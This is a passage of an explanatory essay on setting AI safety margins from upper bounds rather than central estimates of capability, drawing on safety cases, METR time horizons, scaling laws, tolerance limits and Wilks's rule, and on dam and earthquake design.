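# Upper Bounds and Central Estimates of AI Capability in Setting Safety Margins

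## Why a safety margin needs more than an average

A safety margin is the gap engineers leave between the load they expect a structure to carry and the load at which it would fail, to allow for error in both figures. AI developers and regulators apply the same idea to an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. They estimate the capability and compare it with a capability threshold, the level at which they require stronger safeguards. The further the estimate is below the threshold, the wider the margin.

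How wide a safety margin must be depends on how wrong the capability estimate could be. Most methods of measuring or forecasting AI capability yield a central estimate, such as a mean, a median or a best-fitting curve, which the true value may exceed about half the time. A central estimate is useful for describing what a system typically does, but a developer who proposes to go without a safeguard needs an upper bound on what the system might do. Statisticians use several kinds of upper bound.

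### The margin in an aircraft part

Aircraft designers use a simple safety margin. The US rules for small aeroplanes, in the eCFR (the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations), require an applicant to determine the limit loads, in practice the heaviest loads the designers expect in service, and multiply them by a factor of safety of 1.5 to get the ultimate loads. The rotorcraft rules in the eCFR use the same factor and require a structure to carry its limit loads without detrimental or permanent deformation.

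Suppose a wing fitting carries 2,500 newtons in level flight and would carry 10,000 in the worst gust or manoeuvre the designers expect. With a required safety factor of 1.5, it must hold 15,000 newtons. If it breaks at 16,500 in the test rig, its margin of safety is 16,500/15,000 − 1 = 0.10, or ten per cent above the requirement. The designers base this calculation on an upper estimate of the load and do not use the everyday load of 2,500 newtons.

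Two other practices in aircraft engineering matter for AI. First, the small-aeroplane rules in the eCFR require an additional special factor where a critical design value is uncertain, so greater uncertainty requires a stronger design. Second, Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article for people who build their own aeroplanes, explains that each margin applies to one load condition, one location on a part and one mode of failure, not to the whole aircraft. A spar with a large margin against bending may have a very small one against twisting.

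### Capability in the place of the load

For AI, the estimated capability takes the place of the load, and the threshold takes the place of the strength. The comparison is imperfect. Load and strength are both measured in newtons, but capability has no such unit. An engineer who finds the margin too thin can thicken the part, whereas a developer has to add safeguards or train a different model. A deeper difference, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is that engineers build an aircraft to a specification, while developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. Developers therefore have to find the "load" by testing, and the test may miss part of it.

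Developers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Safety cases came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the practice to advanced AI. In that paper, a safety case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%.

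The simplest argument for a safety case is the inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even with every restriction removed. In Clymer and colleagues' account, a red team, people who play the attacker, first lists the ways users or the system itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the dangerous plan either. Developers fine-tune the model on those tasks, training it further on worked examples, and check that it still fails. They must also argue that it will keep failing for as long as it is deployed, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers would be.

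*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for cyberattacks. In one of its risk models, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The argument rests on a claim that testers can check, for instance that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks. If both scores are averages, this last step of the argument has no margin unless the developer adds one.

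Clymer and colleagues propose adding a safety margin, which they define as the distance between what a system can do and the dangerous capability. This is a looser use of the term than in aircraft engineering. They would measure the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If the dangerous task is an autonomous cyberattack in the wild and a system can manage only the second-easiest version, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the two. They consider a margin especially necessary because users keep finding better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools), and no red team will find the best scaffolding in advance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for providers to quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in their evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

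*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early treatment of the subject, predicts that the first safety cases will rest on inability arguments. It expects later systems to cross the thresholds, after which developers must argue that safeguards or the system's own reliable conduct prevent the harm. Feakins and colleagues make a more basic objection, that AI safety cases rely heavily on tests of the finished model. Aircraft engines, by comparison, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only one part of the evidence. If they are right, an error in a test result is more serious in AI than in aviation, because there is less other evidence to reveal it.

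### What the usual measurements estimate

The most common way to measure AI capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks usually scored by the share that a model gets right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes AI performance as "jagged" because systems fail at some easy tasks and succeed at some very hard ones. An average hides this unevenness, so two models can both score 60% when only one of them gets the dangerous items right. Bengio and colleagues also list errors in both directions. Scores are too high when developers have trained a model on the benchmark's own questions, and laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. But results also depend so much on the prompt and the choice of examples that it is hard to prove a system *cannot* do something, and an inability argument depends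 on that proof.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in human working time. It measures the difficulty of each task in a large set by how long skilled people take to complete it. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for their chance of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Bengio and colleagues give the best systems of 2025 a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The best models have since gone well beyond both.

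A cautious safety margin is based on what a model *might* do. That estimate lies above the 50% horizon, because a model with a 50% horizon of two hours still completes some tasks that take a person far longer. The 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon, so it is a cautious figure for a manager who wants to delegate work, but not for setting a safety margin.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a developer set a threshold at 30 minutes and measured a model at 3, the tenfold margin would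 give much less protection than it appears to.

Whether horizons are too high overall is disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research task that a system can handle. Consistent with this, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This evidence is mostly about typical, messy work. It lowers the central estimate for such work, but it is less informative about a well-defined dangerous task, such as breaking into a server, where a program can check success.

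Scaling laws are the third tool, and the one that developers can use before a model exists. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or its training compute. The standard form, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

L = E + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b)

Here L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A and B set how large the penalties are for having a small model and for having little data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those penalties shrink. If a were one third, a model eight times larger would have half the size penalty, because 8^(-1/3)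 = 1/2. Researchers obtain E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the losses of a series of training runs. The approach is still in use at the frontier. In December 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* reported that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of L.

The formula gives a central estimate in two ways, because L is an average over a great many tokens and the fitted curve runs through the middle of the observed losses. L is also not a direct measure of any capability that a threshold would name. Bengio and colleagues recall that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the formula would have predicted the same loss before and after.

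### The price of an error on each side

A developer that underestimates a model's capability releases it without safeguards it needs. Overestimating the capability leads to unneeded safeguards, which add expense, cause delays and annoy honest users with refusals. In 2025 several companies chose to risk overestimating. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and that the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

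Let p be the exceedance probability, the chance that a model is above the threshold. Let H be the expected harm if it is above the threshold and has no safeguards, and let C be the cost of the safeguards. The expected harm without safeguards is p·H, so adding them is better on average whenever p is greater than C/H. If the harm is fifty times the cost, safeguards are worth adding once p exceeds 2%. A developer who waits until the central estimate reaches the threshold is waiting until p is about one half, which is sensible only if the harm is no more than twice the cost of preventing it.

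The calculation assumes that the safeguards work completely and that someone can put H and C in the same unit. Goemans and colleagues doubt that such precision is possible, and they chose a qualitative risk threshold because nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. C is also not always small. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work. A higher C raises the tolerable p, but for severe harms the tolerable p would have to rise very far to reach one half.

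Suppose two models both score 40 points on a suite of proxy tasks, and the threshold is 60. Testers ran Model X on several hundred tasks with many prompts and tools, and Model Y on a few dozen tasks with one prompt. Assume the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the standard deviations in the table.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 40 | 40 |
| Threshold | 60 | 60 |
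| Standard deviation of the error | 5 | 15 |
| Chance that the true capability is above 60 | 0.003% | 9% |
| Margin needed to keep that chance at 2% | about 10 | about 31 |
| Margin available | 20 | 20 |

Both models have a margin of 20 points. For X, that is four standard deviations, about twice what the 2% rule requires. For Y, it is one and a third standard deviations, which is inadequate. Anyone who looked only at the averages would treat the two models alike. Y's developer can add safeguards or do more testing, since better evidence reduces the margin the model needs. The example understates Y's risk because real errors from weak prompting mostly push the measured score below what the model could reach, whereas a bell curve treats errors in either direction as equally likely.

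### Today's model and the next one

An upper bound can describe either of two quantities, which need different evidence. The first is what an already trained model can do. Testers can reduce uncertainty about this by running more tasks, tuning prompts, attaching tools or fine-tuning the model. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tests themselves, which may include too few tasks, involve too little effort to draw out the model's best performance, or use samples too small to catch rare successes. What the model can do also changes a little after training ends, because a model often does better when its users give it more computing power per answer.

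The other quantity is what the next models will do. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, so a developer has to extrapolate from a scaling law or a trend. For a model that may change while in use, Clymer and colleagues mention extending the relationship between training compute and capability to show that a comfortable margin remains. The need now arises earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A developer who writes such documentation mid-run has to make some claim about an unfinished model.

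A safety margin that is ample for today's model can be too small for its successors. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and the threshold is sixteen hours, the horizon must double three times to reach the threshold. Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months, which would close the gap in 21 months. Newsroom America gives four months, which would close it in 12. Both figures are central estimates of a trend, yet using the shorter one cuts the time available nearly in half.

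The trend itself can also change, and then the error band around the old fit helps little. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with access to internal data, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times. Even the bottom of that range is faster than a forecast from the earlier data would have allowed for. The finding needs some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, and because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. The full title of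 METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

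## What "upper bound" can mean

When statisticians, engineers and AI developers speak of an upper bound, they can mean any of five things. A confidence limit is an upper limit on a fitted quantity such as an average. A prediction limit applies to the next single case, and a tolerance limit applies to a chosen share of all cases, such as 95%. A record envelope is the highest value anyone has seen so far. A true maximum is a level no case can exceed. For the same model, these can differ enough to change a decision about safeguards.

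### Three limits from twenty scores

Suppose testers score a model 20 times, each time on a new random sample of tasks from one large pool. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the capability threshold is 60.

The confidence limit concerns the model's long-run average, the mean it would reach if testers repeated the test indefinitely. SAS's *The CAPABILITY Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the one-sided formula:

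mean + t·s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of scores. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, which accounts for s being only an estimate. For 20 scores and 95% confidence, t is 1.729, and the limit is 50 + 1.729 × 5/√20 = 51.9.

The prediction limit concerns the twenty-first score. That score has its own scatter, with variance s², and the sample mean is also a little wrong, with variance s²/n. The two variances add up, so the formula becomes:

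mean + t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

This gives 50 + 1.729 × 5 × √1.05 = 58.9.

The tolerance limit concerns every score the model could get from this pool. It needs two percentages, the share of cases that should lie below the limit and the confidence that at least that share does. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, points out that a tolerance limit is the same thing as a confidence limit on a percentile. For bell-curve data the formula is:

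mean + k·s

The factor k increases with both percentages and decreases with sample size. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, calculates it as 2.396 for 20 scores, a 95% share and 95% confidence. The limit is therefore 50 + 2.396 × 5 = 62.0.

With a threshold of 60, the confidence limit leaves a margin of about 8 points and the prediction limit leaves about 1, but the tolerance limit exceeds the threshold by 2 points.

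A developer can also start from the threshold and estimate the exceedance probability, which is the chance that a score is above it. If the mean and standard deviation were exactly 50 and 5, 2.3% of scores would exceed 60. Because both are estimated from a small sample, the chance that the next score exceeds 60 is about 3.3%. For the whole pool, the developer can be 95% confident only that no more than about 9% of scores exceed 60. Mendizábal Sanz treats the exceedance probability as a failure probability, using the same analogy of load and strength as in the aircraft fitting.

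### Why people usually report the confidence limit

The 95% in a "95% upper limit" of 51.9 refers only to the average, so individual scores can exceed the limit, and in this example about 35% do. Similarly, an interval around a 50% time horizon shows how precisely testers know the horizon, but gives no limit on the longest task the model might complete.

Statisticians have long distinguished intervals for an average from intervals for a share of cases, as Proschan (1952) did in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, an address to the American Statistical Association. But according to the publisher's description of *Statistical Intervals* (Meeker, Hahn and Escobar, 2017), a standard textbook, introductory courses often neglect prediction and tolerance intervals even though practitioners frequently need them. Software use also suggests that tolerance intervals are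 neglected. Young describes his package as the only one devoted to them in R, a widely used statistical language, and counted about 15 downloads a day in 2015.

There are also good reasons to prefer a confidence limit. Researchers mostly want to know whether one model is better than another, so they need to know how precisely they have measured each average. A confidence limit is also right for safety when the dangerous quantity is itself an average, such as a model's success rate at one fixed task, but it is a poor choice when harm comes from cases of unusually good performance.

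### Ignorance and variation

Mendizábal Sanz separates two causes of uncertainty. Ignorance, which engineers call epistemic uncertainty, is the observer's lack of information, and more data reduces it. Variability, or aleatory uncertainty, is a property of the quantity itself that remains however much data is collected.

The two behave very differently as a sample grows. The table shows the three limits for larger and smaller samples, assuming a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5.

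| 95% upper limit | 10 scores | 20 scores | 200 scores | Unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence limit on the mean | 52.9 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Prediction limit for the next score | 59.6 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Tolerance limit for 95% of scores | 64.6 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 58.2 |

The confidence limit accounts only for uncertainty about the mean, so it approaches the mean as testing increases. A developer who tests more thoroughly and reports this limit will eventually report a figure that nearly half of all scores exceed. The prediction and tolerance limits fall only as far as 58.2, the 95th percentile of the scores. The remaining 8.2 points above the mean come from variation in the scores, which further testing will not reduce.

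A prediction limit combines ignorance and variation into one percentage, while a tolerance limit gives a separate percentage for each. Mendizábal Sanz favours tolerance limits for regulators, mainly because they usually give the stricter test.

Whether a difference between scores counts as variation depends on who controls its cause. Randomness in a model's answers makes scores differ by luck, but an attacker can choose the prompt, keeping the best one and discarding the others. A tolerance limit over randomly chosen prompts would therefore be too low for a model that faces attackers. Nuclear analysts make a similar distinction when they model a burst pipe, drawing many inputs at random but searching for the worst size and position of the break.

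### Wilks's rule

The formulas above assume a bell curve, which can be badly wrong in the upper tail. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) used a skewed distribution as a test case. Its 99th percentile is about 39, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put it at about 31.

In 1941, the American statistician Samuel Wilks published a method for setting limits without assuming the shape of the distribution. Walter Shewhart, a founder of industrial quality control, had asked for limits that factories could use to accept or reject parts. In the simplest form of the method, the largest result from 59 independent runs lies above 95% of all cases, with 95% confidence.

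To prove this, let q be the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of cases fall below. One random run falls below q with probability 0.95, so all 59 runs fall below q with probability 0.95^59, which is 0.0485. Otherwise at least one run is above q, so the largest run is above 95% of cases. The probability of that is 1 − 0.0485 = 0.9515, just over 95%. With 58 runs it is 0.949, just under 95%.

For any other share γ of cases and number of runs N, the confidence is 1 − γ^N. Testers can be only 64% confident that the largest of the 20 scores in the example lies above 95% of cases. To be 95% confident of covering 99% of cases, they need 299 runs, and to cover 99.9% with the same confidence, they need 2,995.

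Opinions differ on whether the rule is cautious enough. Pál and Makai simulated it with their skewed distribution, whose true 95th percentile is 27.7. They took the largest of 58 values, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that 949 of the maxima were above 27.7, against 950 expected in theory. The limits therefore held about as often as they should. But the maxima ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, and 224 of them were higher than the maximum of Pál and Makai's first sample. They conclude that the 95/95 standard needs a larger safety margin.

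Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, raise the opposite objection, that the 59-run limit tends to be too high. On a standard bell curve the true 95th percentile is 1.645, and they put the limit at 2.313, about 41% higher. In the units of the example, the limit is 61.6 and the true value is 58.2. Mendizábal Sanz thinks a regulator may welcome this tendency, since it pushes results closer to the acceptance limit.

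These findings are compatible because the largest of 59 runs usually overshoots the 95th percentile but is still far below the worst case of a skewed distribution. Testers can reduce the overshoot by doing more runs and using the second largest of 93 or the third largest of 124. These also qualify as 95/95 limits, and they vary less from one sample to the next. To allow fewer cases above the limit, testers would instead need a limit that covers more than 95% of cases.

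### Records and ceilings

Under Wilks's rule, the highest value in a sample is a tolerance limit that covers only a stated share of cases. People often treat it as a ceiling instead. For example, if 20 models have taken a test and the best scored 59, they may conclude that no model can score higher.

That bound is weak when many more cases follow. If 21 scores come independently from the same population, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the twenty-first exceeds the other 20 with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. The highest of 20 scores is therefore about as good as a 95% prediction limit for one more case, without assuming a normal distribution. For 20 more cases, the chance that at least one exceeds it is one half. For 200 more, it is 200/220, or 91%. The 224 higher maxima in Pál and Makai's simulation are unsurprising, because on average a second sample of the same size has a higher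 maximum half the time.

No sample, however large, can show that a higher value is impossible, so the evidence for a true maximum has to come from a mechanism or a definition. Engineers still dispute whether such maxima exist for floods and earthquakes. In AI, the clearest examples are properties of the measurement. No model can score above 100% on a benchmark, but a model that reaches 100% may be able to do much harder things. The scaling law also puts a ceiling on performance, since its formula does not let the loss fall below E, but the fitted value of E is uncertain.

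Engineers sometimes approximate a true maximum by using pessimistic values in every part of a calculation. Mendizábal Sanz describes the result as a percentile of "very high (but unknown)" order, so it may be very cautious, but nobody can say how often the true value would exceed it. He also warns that the worst inputs do not always produce the worst output, because parts of a complicated system can offset each other.

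### From one model to the next

Wilks's rule assumes that every run is an independent random draw from one population that does not change. Reactor analysts can meet this condition by running a simulation many times with random inputs. Their limit holds for the simulation's outputs, so they have to account separately for the difference between the simulation and a real reactor.

AI testers can come close to the condition when they run one finished model, with fixed settings, on random tasks from a fixed pool. Successive models do not meet it, for two reasons. The first is drift, which occurs because developers train new models to beat the old ones and usually succeed. Without drift, the newest of 20 models would have the highest score only 5% of the time. If every model scores higher than its predecessor, the next one is certain to set a new record, whether there were 59 earlier models or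 5,900.

The other problem is that successive models from the same developer are not independent, because developers reuse data, code and whole models. Suppose 60 models consist of 12 families of five, and the members of each family score almost the same. The sample then contains about 12 independent results, and the confidence that its maximum lies above 95% of cases drops from 95% to 46%.

A forecaster can try to correct for the drift by fitting a trend and applying the rule to each model's distance from the trend line. This assumes that the trend and the scatter around it stay the same, instead of assuming that the scores come from an unchanging population. The trend can change too, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest.

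Coverage is a check on whatever method the forecaster uses. Outcomes should exceed about two of 40 prediction limits set at the 95% level. If they exceed ten of the 40, coverage is 75% and the limits were too low, no matter how sound the formula looked.

### Which limit a margin needs

The tolerance limit usually fits best when a developer will release one model to many users, because the margin has to hold for nearly all of the many cases those users will produce. A prediction limit is enough when the decision concerns one future case, such as the next model in a series, provided the series is stable. The record is useful as a check, since a proposed bound must be wrong if some model has already scored above it.

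Someone still has to choose the share of cases the tolerance limit covers, and 95% is only a convention. If 1% of cases are dangerous, 59 random runs will miss all of them 55% of the time. Where the cases are models, the 2% rule from the previous section would require a limit that covers 98% of them, which takes 149 independent draws by Wilks's rule. Testers can run one model 149 times, but the industry has not produced 149 independent frontier models from an unchanging population and never will. For future models, the developer therefore has to rely on a fitted distribution, which depends on assumptions about the tail.

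The problem is harder when a model has to stay below several limits at once, such as separate limits for cyberattacks, biology and autonomous operation. If 95% of cases satisfy each of three limits, as few as 85% may satisfy all three. Mendizábal Sanz therefore considers it safer for a regulator to require that all the limits hold together, at the same confidence, than to test each one separately.

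### What a stated bound has to include

"The upper bound is 62" has no definite meaning on its own. A complete version for the example would be "With 95% confidence, at least 95% of this model's scores on random selections of tasks from this pool lie below 62.0, for this prompt, these tools and this amount of computing power per answer, as long as the model stays the same."

Each part of that sentence affects the limit. Covering 99% of scores raises Young's factor to 3.295 and the limit to 66.5. Keeping the 95% share but requiring 99% confidence gives a limit of 64.0. The period also matters, because a prediction limit of 58.9 is valid for one further score, but a limit that all of the next 20 scores stay under with at least 95% confidence is about 66.3.

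The population and the conditions matter more than any of these adjustments, because no formula can correct for them. The same 20 numbers could be 20 runs of one model, the scores of one model under 20 different prompts, or the scores of 20 different models. The upper bound is 62.0 in every case, but it accounts for variation between runs in the first, between prompts in the second and between models in the third. If the developer later gives the model a new tool, the 62.0 no longer applies, because nobody has sampled scores with that tool.

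## Maximum credible events in dam and earthquake design

Dam and earthquake engineers have to design for events far rarer than any in their records. For most of the past century they estimated the largest event that could happen at a site and built for it. Dam designers use the probable maximum precipitation, the greatest depth of rain they think possible, to derive the probable maximum flood. Earthquake engineers use the maximum credible earthquake. Engineers in both fields have found reasons to doubt that anyone can know such a maximum, and many now prefer to design for a level with a stated, very small probability of being exceeded. AI developers who want an upper bound on capability face the same choice but have different evidence to base it on.

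### How meteorologists estimate the largest storm

The method goes back to a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. According to the US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), the Miami Conservancy District, which had to protect Ohio's Miami River valley, compiled a catalogue of extreme storms from around the country. Its engineers worked out what those storms would have done over the valley. Federal dam builders adopted the catalogue in the 1930s, and the US Weather Bureau added a correction for moisture in the 1940s. The resulting estimates became the standard for nuclear power plants and for high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people. The United States has more than 16,000 such dams.

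The data on many of the largest storms in the catalogue come from bucket surveys, in which investigators visited an area after a storm and measured the water in any container that had stood outside. Two of these measurements are still world records: 560 mm in 2.75 hours at D'Hanis, Texas, in 1935, measured from a cattle trough, and 780 mm in 4.5 hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942, measured from a mason jar.

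Meteorologists next decide which of the storms could have happened at the site. They call this storm transposition, and it gives them many more extreme storms than any one valley has experienced. They then scale each storm up to the wettest air it could have had. In the National Academies' account, the calculation starts from four factors:

P = E·q·w·D

P is the depth of rain, q is the moisture in the air, w is the speed of the updraught, D is the duration, and E is the efficiency with which the storm turns moisture into rain. Nobody measured updraughts in the old storms. Meteorologists therefore assume that at least one storm in the catalogue had an updraught and an efficiency close to the maximum, and that only its moisture fell short. The largest possible rainfall is then:

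P_max = P_obs × (q_max / q_obs)

Suppose a storm dropped 400 mm of rain when the air above it held 50 mm of water, and the wettest air on record there held 65 mm. Scaling the rainfall by the ratio of 65 to 50 gives 520 mm. If the dam is in a drier region where the air holds at most 60 mm, meteorologists multiply by 60/65 and get 480 mm. They also correct for mountains, which force air to rise and drop more rain.

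After treating every relevant storm this way, meteorologists draw a smooth curve over the largest values for each duration and area. This curve, the envelope, fills gaps where the catalogue has no storm of a particular duration or area.

To calculate the probable maximum flood, hydrologists enter the estimated storm, the pattern of its rain and the wetness of the ground beforehand into a model of the river basin. The model gives the flow at the dam over time, which designers use to size the dam and its spillway, the channel that releases excess water.

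A few judgements can greatly change an estimate of probable maximum precipitation. Several recent state studies in the eastern United States produced estimates 20 to 60 per cent below the federal ones, largely because their analysts restricted where crucial storms, especially Smethport, could have occurred. Meteorologists also cap the moisture ratio at 1.5, and the National Academies' committee found no clear justification for that number. The formula holds the updraught constant as moisture rises, but research suggests that wetter air strengthens the inflow. One-hour extreme rainfall rises by about 1.5 to 2 times the increase in moisture, so the method can underestimate rainfall in short storms.

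### The case against the bound

At the request of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a National Academies committee reviewed the method for estimating probable maximum precipitation. It found that definitions of this maximum had always assumed that rainfall has an upper limit, but that no compelling case for such a limit had emerged from physics or statistics. Storms have also exceeded the estimates, including one at Prescott, Arizona, in September 1983 that dropped 1.14 times the estimated maximum for a general storm over six hours and 100 square kilometres.

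The committee could not attach an error band to the existing estimates because the catalogue is not a statistical sample. Investigators surveyed storms that killed people or damaged railways, and often missed storms in unpopulated areas. They also surveyed fewer storms once the government stopped building large dams. The catalogue can show how bad storms have been, but not how many comparable storms are missing from it. Even a complete catalogue would be short, since rainfall records cover roughly 10 to 100 years and the storms at issue may occur once in 10,000 to 10 million years.

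The committee therefore recommended a new definition, under which probable maximum precipitation is a depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a stated climate period. Someone then has to choose the probability. If all 16,000 high-hazard dams were built for a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, about two would fail catastrophically each year (16,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.6), which the committee thought society would probably not accept. Small probabilities for each dam add up across the country, and the same multiplication applies to a developer whose model has millions of users.

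Estimates of the probability of exceeding a design bound can be very uncertain. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the National Academies report an average estimate of about 1 in 21,000 per year for the chance of exceeding the probable maximum precipitation, but the range of uncertainty spans nearly a factor of 1,000. A dam owner who replaces the old bound with a probability acknowledges that the bound can be exceeded, but that probability is still poorly known.

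The main defence of the old method is that failures caused by floods above the design criteria have been "exceedingly rare", as the committee accepted. The committee's chair, James Smith of Princeton University, called the assumption of a maximum "the original sin and a brilliant engineering stroke" in Leslie (2024), *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric*. An earlier National Academies review, in 1994, listed flaws in the method but advised against immediate widespread change, partly because no clearly better method existed.

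The record is good evidence that the estimates are high enough for most purposes, but it cannot show that nothing larger is possible. If each of 16,000 dams had a 1 in a million chance per year of a flood above its design, one such flood would occur somewhere in the country about every 60 years on average. Engineers could go a whole career without seeing one and still be wrong to call it impossible. Some dams designed for less extreme floods have also failed. Heavy rain in October 2015 led to 50 dam failures in South Carolina, mostly on small rivers, and many state regulators require only a fraction of the probable maximum flood for some classes of dam.

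Some regulators and engineers were using probabilities before the committee reported. Australian guidance has assigned them to these estimates since 1987, and the American Nuclear Society replaced the "probable maximum" approach to floods with a probabilistic one in 2019. NOAA has been slower to act on the 2024 recommendation. The U.S. Code's *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates* requires a plan for new national estimates within six years of the study and at least every ten years after that. Leslie reported that the first set, due by 2030, would have to be interim, because researchers need five to ten years to produce estimates from climate models.

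By October 2026 the new definition was still with a working group, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*. NOAA had put 40 extreme storms into a public database and expected its first complete long simulations in early to mid 2027. Mahoney, who leads the project, had warned in late 2025 that it was unclear what would replace funding that was expected to run out in September 2026. Dam owners also have practical worries. Kinder and Margo (2025), in *Probable Maximums Should Probably Have Rare Probabilities*, say it is difficult to extrapolate credibly to such rare events, and they expect the change from a limit to a probability to significantly affect dam-safety decisions.

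### The maximum credible earthquake

The maximum credible earthquake is the largest that engineers consider reasonable for a known fault or region, given what geologists know about it. To estimate it, geologists map the faults near a site and judge how long a section of each could break at once. They convert that length into a magnitude with a formula fitted to past earthquakes. A widely used version, which Wells and Coppersmith published in 1994, is:

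M = 5.08 + 1.16·log₁₀(L)

M is the magnitude and L is the length of the surface break in kilometres. A 50 km break gives a magnitude of about 7.05. This is a central estimate, and observed magnitudes scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.28. If an engineer uses the fitted value for the longest plausible break as the maximum magnitude, half of all breaks of that length would exceed it.

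In a deterministic analysis, engineers then place the maximum credible earthquake at the nearest point of the fault and use a second fitted formula to predict how hard the ground would shake at the site. They usually design for the median or for the 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above it. If the median is 0.4 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the natural logarithm of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.6, the 84th percentile is 0.4 × e^0.6 = 0.73 g. About 16% of these earthquakes would shake the site harder than that.

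A probabilistic analysis, which the engineer Allin Cornell introduced in 1968, also counts how often earthquakes occur. It adds up the contributions of every possible earthquake:

λ(a) = Σ ν_i · P(shaking > a in earthquake i)

Here ν_i is the number of times earthquake i occurs per year, and λ(a) is the number of times per year that shaking at the site exceeds level a. The engineer chooses an acceptable λ, such as 1 in 10,000 per year, and finds the corresponding level of shaking.

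If the earthquake in the example occurs every 1,000 years, shaking exceeds 0.73 g about once in 6,000 years. If it occurs every 50,000 years, shaking exceeds that level about once in 300,000 years. Deterministic analysis sets the design level at 0.73 g in both cases. Supporters of probabilistic analysis object that this leads to the same spending on very different risks, and that using the 84th percentile is an unexplained choice about probability.

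Supporters of deterministic analysis, such as the geologist Ellis Krinitzsky, reply that the probabilities for very rare earthquakes rest on little data. They think a dam above a city should survive the largest earthquake a nearby fault can produce, however rare. They also value a design scenario because other engineers can check it more easily than a probabilistic result, which combines hundreds of scenarios and expert judgements. Many engineers do both kinds of analysis.

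The dispute turns partly on whether anyone can estimate the largest earthquake a fault can produce.

### What a record can show about a ceiling

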